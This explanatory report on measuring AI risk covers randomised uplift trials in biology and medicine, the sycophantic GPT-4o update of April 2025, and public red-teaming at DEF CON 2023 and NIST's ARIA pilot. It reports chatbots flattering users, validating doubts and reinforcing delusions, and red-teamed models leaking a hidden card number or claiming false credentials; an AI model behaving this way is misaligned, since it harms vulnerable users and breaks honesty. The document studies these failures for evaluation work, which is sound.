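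The first chatbot would do well in a test like CCDH's and badly in one like GAO's, and the second would do the reverse. Which one is more dangerous depends on who uses it. The first is more useful to an organised attacker who is prepared to lie, while the second might do more harm to an angry teenager by treating his interest in violence as normal, even if it doesn't give him a usable plan.

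## Testing people with and without AI: controlled trials

GAO could not tell how much the chatbots had added to its attack plans, because it had no comparison group working without them.

With such a group, researchers can calculate uplift by subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

If 30% of people complete a task with a chatbot and 25% complete it with only a search engine, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Without the search-only group, someone might credit the chatbot with the full 30%.

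Researchers also report uplift as a ratio, which can give a different impression from the absolute increase. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate, while a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.2. But among 1,000 people, the first rise adds 10 successes and the second adds 100.

The two groups also have to be alike. If people chose whether to use AI, the most motivated people might choose it, and some of their success would be due to their own effort. With random assignment, apart from the use of AI, the groups differ only by chance, and statistics can account for those differences.

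### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

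A high benchmark score did not show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge to get results in a laboratory, though a poor score would have been reassuring, since a model that knows little biology can't teach much.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

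Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous virus.

The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about six weeks into the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help someone who didn't have to get past those filters.

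All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample. The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered this measure in advance, so they could not later pick whichever one gave the most striking result.

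Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Task | Uplift in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
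| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial did not establish uplift on any task. It did not rule uplift out either, because the interval for the main result extends to 6.9 points, and a rise of that size would have more than doubled the success rate of the group without AI.

The strongest evidence that AI helped came from the cell-growing task. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The gap was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. That comparison is less reliable because people dropped out after random assignment, and those who stayed in each group may have differed. Testing several tasks also makes it more likely that one will show a benefit by chance.

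Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers ran the combined analysis because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had registered in advance. The figures suggest that these models gave novices modest help, and they make a very large effect unlikely.

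A panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected more, predicting that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Laboratory work is one step towards such an outbreak, and AI might not make the other steps any easier.

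### Why the help was so modest

One explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to convey in text.

Novices may also struggle to use a model well. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks in precise technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have checked one for signs of trouble. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

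The models also made mistakes. For the DNA task, the AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models that beat experts on a benchmark were unreliable when beginners asked for help with a real experiment, so the participants' inexperience explains only part of the trial's result.

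This matters because developers can correct bad advice by building better models. Some biosecurity specialists also doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial provides mixed evidence for their argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which beginners traditionally learn from a mentor, but about 93% of the same group failed to complete all three core tasks in eight weeks.

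Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for comparing people with and without AI. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it helped.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

In the biology trial, the fear was that AI would help too much, but a University of Oxford trial looked at the opposite danger, that a chatbot would fail people who relied on it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

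Each participant read about a medical problem as though it were their own, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night out. They had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each case.

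The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: one on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases to the models with no person involved.

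| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

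People with chatbots did about as well as the comparison group at choosing what to do, so there was no measurable uplift. The uplift was negative for identifying conditions. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio implies that about 47% of the comparison group did, an uplift of roughly −14 percentage points.

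The table shows two points where participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge. First, participants often didn't describe the case fully. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out important information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more symptoms later. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants had to choose between them.

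The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One conversation ended with the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other with advice to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it less clearly. The cases mostly involved common conditions, so results might differ for rare ones. The three models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users would do any better.

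### Predicting outcomes from a model's answers

In both trials, a model's performance on its own was a poor guide to what people achieved with it, but the error had opposite consequences for safety. The mid-2025 models' expert-level scores on biology benchmarks overstated how dangerous they were when used by novices, while the 2024 models' good medical answers overstated how useful they were.

An expert red teamer could make either mistake. In biology, an expert knows which questions to ask and can fix a faulty answer without noticing how much a beginner would have struggled. In medicine, an expert who typed in a complete description of a case would usually have seen a relevant condition in the reply and found nothing to report. Leaving out symptoms on purpose might expose some bad advice, but it would not show how often real patients leave them out or how many ignore good advice.

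Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 questions from a medical benchmark, chosen to cover the same conditions as their ten cases. Across the cases, benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using the models. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

The Oxford researchers also tried replacing the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and they struggled with different cases. Microsoft's systematic measurement also relies on simulated users, though adversarial ones. The Oxford result is a good reason to check simulated users against human ones. It doesn't show that Microsoft's measurements are wrong, because it involved simulated patients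 rather than attackers.

### How many people a trial needs

Active Site chose its sample size by assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Because far fewer people succeeded than assumed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

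Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. With n people in each group, the standard error of the measured difference, which describes how much it varies by chance, is

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)/n] = √(0.1375/n).

In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. The true difference here is 0.05, so

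n = 2.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.1375/0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 431.

The trial would need about 430 people per group, or 860 in total, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. By the same formula, the required sample size grows quickly when success is rare.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
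| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Like clean benchmark results, trials therefore provide little evidence about rare harms. Researchers can partly get around this by measuring intermediate steps that more people complete, as Hong and colleagues did. They then have to judge whether progress on those steps matters, and how much, if almost nobody finishes the whole task.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, although some costs would not grow with the number of participants. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than staff. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Benchmarks are not always cheaper than trials, and LAB-Bench, a prominent set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million.

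### What a trial leaves out

Researchers can't ethically ask novices to make a dangerous virus, or leave sick people to depend on an unproven chatbot, so they have to study substitutes, which can be easier or harder than the real task. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

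Participants' motivation also differs from an attacker's. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. An attacker might persist for years, or might lack the discipline to attend 39 sessions. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

Each trial also covers only one kind of user. Active Site's result applies to beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more from the same model because they could recognise its mistakes. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by AISI, applied the method to computer security, with 157 people attempting cybersecurity challenges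 between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial concerned attackers below expert level, whom professional red teams represent poorly.

### Results that go out of date

Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, according to METR. Medical trials lag further behind. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. The median for preprints, which researchers post before formal review, was three months.

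Stronger models have been tested more on the accuracy of their advice than on its effect on people. In a November 2026 reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those in the biology trial. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method for a task, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. This removes one reason novices failed, so the trial's modest result probably understates how much current models would help them. But the reanalysis was not a new trial, so it can't show how many more novices would now succeed. In the Oxford study, models that could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time still did not help their users to name one.

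METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every new model. For this to work, benchmark scores would have to correlate with people's results, and in the Oxford study they mostly did not. Developers would also have to be able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a large uplift, so the plan would not work for open-weight models.

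## Harm without an attacker: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. Nobody had attacked the model, and it had done well in most of OpenAI's tests.

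OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable". A fuller account published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

### How the training changed

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

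The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user feedback for 10%, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

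### What the checks found

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert trials | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some said it felt slightly off |
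| A/B test | How a small number of real users reacted to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, and in March 2025 it had published a study of the subject with the MIT Media Lab, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. But this work was not yet part of its pre-release tests.

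Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had helped make the model sycophantic. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too, so the good result was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

OpenAI red teams its most advanced new models and risky new product features, but its account of this update doesn't mention any red teaming. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

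Managers then had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. They launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

### Four days in public

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

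By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so although OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, people had already had a very large number of conversations with it.

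The late-March version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Restoring an even earlier version would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, and an update that lasted a few days cannot explain those that developed over months. Still, they suggest that a less obvious danger remained after public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the most irritating version of the model.

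### Why a search for forbidden answers would miss it

A red teamer usually looks for an output that breaks a rule, but many sycophantic answers don't break any. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister is secretly working against her, and the chatbot replies that this must be painful and that she is right to trust her instincts. A reviewer who read only that reply would probably see ordinary sympathy. After fifty such replies over a month, the woman might be certain of something false and no longer speaking to her sister.

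The same reply might help another user whose sister really was working against her. Whether the reply does harm depends on who receives it and what came before, and a test that scores single answers to invented prompts leaves out both. The harmed user may also like the conversation and give it a thumbs-up.

Long conversations create a second difficulty, because safeguards that work at the start may weaken later. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Raine, a California teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death that April.

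But part of the April fault was visible in single answers, as in the cereal café example, so a benchmark could have caught that part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 and that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't have one.

### Did the testers find it?

On another reading of the episode, testing caught the problem but OpenAI released the update anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version prolonged conversations and validated users too much. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return daily to this version, and daily return was a measure that mattered greatly to the product team.

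OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had named the problem, but they agree that people sensed something the metrics did not show and that managers acted on the metrics.

It is harder to say how much weight the warning deserved. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out fine. But delaying a personality update does little harm compared with distressing vulnerable users, so a fairly weak warning could have justified a delay. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy, so the testers' judgement was its only evidence on the subject.

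Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

Commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

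### Users in distress

That same month, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table applies these estimates to ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million by then.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
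|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows cannot be added together, because one person can show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

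To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and analysed a sample of real ChatGPT use. It warned that the figures might change substantially as its methods improved. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare, so even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it adds about 240,000 people. The total is about 560,000, or 0.07% of users, which matches the share OpenAI reported. But more than 40% of those flagged are false alarms, and the detector misses 80,000 real cases. Other error rates would give the same total from a much higher or lower true number.

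The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because OpenAI had no comparison group. They do show that many vulnerable people were probably talking to ChatGPT, and that its answers to them mattered. If it responded badly to only 1% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal intent, that would be 12,000 people a week.

Small percentages also help explain why an A/B test can miss this kind of harm. Among 100,000 typical users, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania, and their experience could be terrible without noticeably changing the average rating.

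OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, though they compared the updated model with GPT-4o, not the earlier GPT-5. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so their ratings are not an undisputed standard for checking an automated judge.

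### Testing for slow harms in 2026

Since October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests have covered emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Some newer tests are designed to detect danger that emerges gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intentions. The company deliberately chooses difficult cases, so the failure rates don't indicate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

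Warning signs can also be spread across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger for the model to consult later. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain.

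Outside researchers have built larger tests with simulated users. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated people in crisis and 77 model versions from eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check the behaviours it scored. GPT-4o and two other older models reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models.

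This is good evidence of progress, because every model faced the same simulated people, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to real people. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients did much better than human participants. Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic, but they still cannot be harmed. The researchers could also test the older models only through developers' interfaces, without the safeguards that ChatGPT users would have had.

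OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most such tests focus on emergencies. Its benchmark, which more than 80 mental health professionals helped develop, also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. These topics are closer to the conversations in which sycophancy is hard to notice.

Even with a test, someone has to decide what to do about a poor score, including whether gains elsewhere make it acceptable. When OpenAI tested its voice model GPT-Live-1 in July 2026, the model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, worse than its predecessor's 0.88, but improved sharply on requests for illegal help.

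### Forecasts and what happened after release

OpenAI now also tries to predict a model's behaviour from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed the model's last reply and had the new model write another. An automated judge then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same judge to real use and compared the results.

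Across several models, half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate measured later. But the forecast for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was only about a third of the measured rate. With the previous model, the judge had found 12.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged harmful dependency. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall slightly to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 32.1. Over a billion replies, that is about 321,000 harmful ones instead of the predicted 106,000.

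Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix. The method also generates only one new reply, and the earlier replies come from the old model, so it cannot show a user and a new model gradually influencing each other, which matters for sycophancy. Early experiments with several new replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, though those forecasts covered many kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends the method as an addition to red teaming and notes that it can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

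Monitoring after release can catch some of what the simulation misses, because it covers people whom nobody thought to simulate and can follow the same person for weeks. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that measurements of live use also capture changes in how people behave with a model. For example, users may confide more in a warmer chatbot, and records of conversations with its predecessor would not include what they confide.

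But a company has to know what to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, a month before the update, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

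Detection also helps only if someone acts on it in time. ChatGPT can now alert parents when a teenager appears to be in danger. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account, but received no parental alerts.

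## Tests by the public and in ordinary use: DEF CON 2023 and NIST's ARIA pilot

Ordinary users noticed the fault in the GPT-4o update within days, although OpenAI's formal tests had missed it. The public can also test models on purpose, either by trying to break them or by using them for everyday tasks and reporting what happened. In 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacker convention. In NIST's later ARIA pilot, some people attacked chatbots and others used them normally.

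### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a White House-backed red-teaming contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind.

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI each supplied a language model. The organisers reported 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, about 74 per person, in a Business Wire statement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

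Participants had 50 minutes each, and some came back for another turn. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes the format as a "jeopardy-style" competition, in which players pick tasks from a board. The 21 tasks included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, claim to be a licensed therapist or to have some other qualification it could not have, and assert that some group of people was less valuable than others.

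*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, reports that each task drew more than 1,000 submissions. The credit card task drew more than 2,000, and in over 1,000 of those a model revealed the number. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as genuine failures.

That half is not an attack success rate, because people presumably submitted conversations they thought had worked, and the count leaves out the attempts they abandoned. Someone who found a trick could also reuse it on another model. The figure does show that amateurs with less than an hour could make leading 2023 models fail in many different ways.

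When the organisers published a full report in April 2024, they did not claim to have settled how common such failures are, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Humane Intelligence's researchers also said that public red teaming could not replace other measures, as *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports. For example, the contest had covered only text, not images, audio or video.

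### Faults in a system and harms in a society

Drawing on the event, Friedler and colleagues argue that red teaming works well for finding specific faults in a technical system but cannot by itself assess the harms that arise when people use AI in social settings.

Their argument starts from the need to agree on what counts as a failure. Everyone can agree that a model should not reveal a stranger's credit card number, but people disagree about what makes a system fair. A red team that tests for fairness will therefore end up arguing about whether it found anything.

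If a city uses a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit, a red team can find out whether it leaks applicants' records, but not whether it makes the benefit system less fair. Fairness depends on who uses the chatbot, whether people who get a wrong answer can reach a member of staff, and what the city owes to those who give up.

Friedler and colleagues add that a finding is of little use without a plan and budget to fix the problem, and a way for people already harmed to get redress. They want organisations to combine red teaming with public consultation, assessments of a system's likely impact, and external audits, which a few laws have begun to require.

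Two of their recommendations are hard to follow at the same time. They say red teaming works best when organisers define the flaws in advance, but they also value it for finding failures nobody had thought of. DEF CON's organisers fixed all 21 tasks beforehand, which made judging easier but meant that nobody could score points for an unexpected discovery. Some participants thought the contest therefore didn't count as red teaming. One solution is to search freely first and define the flaws afterwards, which is roughly how Microsoft divides the work between its red team and its systematic measurement.

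*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed published accounts of red teaming well beyond DEF CON and found wide variation in its purpose, targets and methods, and in how much testers reported afterwards. The 2023 executive order on AI had mentioned red teaming eight times, so the US government was relying heavily on a practice that had no standard form.

Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer. They do not think the practice is worthless, and they accept that companies may be using it effectively in private. They list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

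Another Data & Society report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), written with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, considers the separate roles of institutions, experts and the public. The distinction mattered at DEF CON, where the public supplied the attacks, but the organisers had already chosen the harms and judges decided which attempts counted.

### What wider participation can fix

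Some people who run public exercises have replied to these criticisms. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) accept that red teaming is "not a silver bullet" but think governments should organise much more of it in public. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, so they have a stake in the proposal.

Kennedy and colleagues point to two weaknesses of in-house testing. A company's testers may be too alike and may rely on the company's own list of harms, and so miss harms that users would name. The standard lists of AI risks are also too general for a particular country or use. The researchers argue that a large and varied group of outsiders can help with both.

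Humane Intelligence ran a challenge with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024 to look for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The results provided data for new benchmarks, which is an improvement over relying on translated tests.

Organisers have also improved the design of public exercises. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a successor event at DEF CON in 2024 that borrowed from the way security researchers report software flaws. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called it less flashy and more procedural than the 2023 contest, because participants were no longer hunting for one-off prompts. CSET still had questions about how red teaming should work and what it could do for safety.

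*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an August 2026 essay from the AI Research Center, recommends that organisers write down before testing which decision the results will inform, exactly which version of the system they are testing, and who must act on the findings. This would remove many of the inconsistencies that Feffer and colleagues found.

These replies answer the complaints about who chooses the harms and how testers report them, but not Friedler and colleagues' main objection. Even ten thousand volunteers from fifty countries would still be trying to make a model fail, and their results would not show what happens to people who rely on it.

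### An unpublished report

A public exercise can also fail to inform the public. In autumn 2024, 457 US residents enrolled in an online contest that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST. In October, about 40 AI researchers, including top scorers from that contest, spent two days red teaming at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They attacked products from four developers and judged how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks was as a guide for testers.

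Participants found 139 new ways to get around safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the report was not published. In a 2025 blog post titled *unofficial publication*, one participant noted that the report went unpublished in January 2025, the month the US presidency changed hands, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. *Wired* revealed the exercise that August. The claim of a political motive comes from press reports, and the exercise's government partner has not confirmed it.

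Without the report, readers cannot tell how serious the 139 failures were, how many were variants of one another or how many attempts it took to produce them. Other testers also do not have the participants' assessment of NIST's list, which might have been more useful to them than the count.

### One chatbot, three kinds of test

NIST did publish the results of a related study, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. ARIA is an attempt to connect what a model can do, how it fails under attack and what happens when people use it. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

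Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks:

- TV Spoilers: discuss a television series without giving away the plot.
- Meal Planner: suggest meals that fit a person's diet, budget and preferences.
- Pathfinder: give accurate travel advice.

NIST chose these tasks as harmless substitutes for more serious problems. A spoiler represents private or dangerous information, an unsuitable recipe represents harmful bias in personalised answers, and an invented landmark represents confident falsehoods in general.

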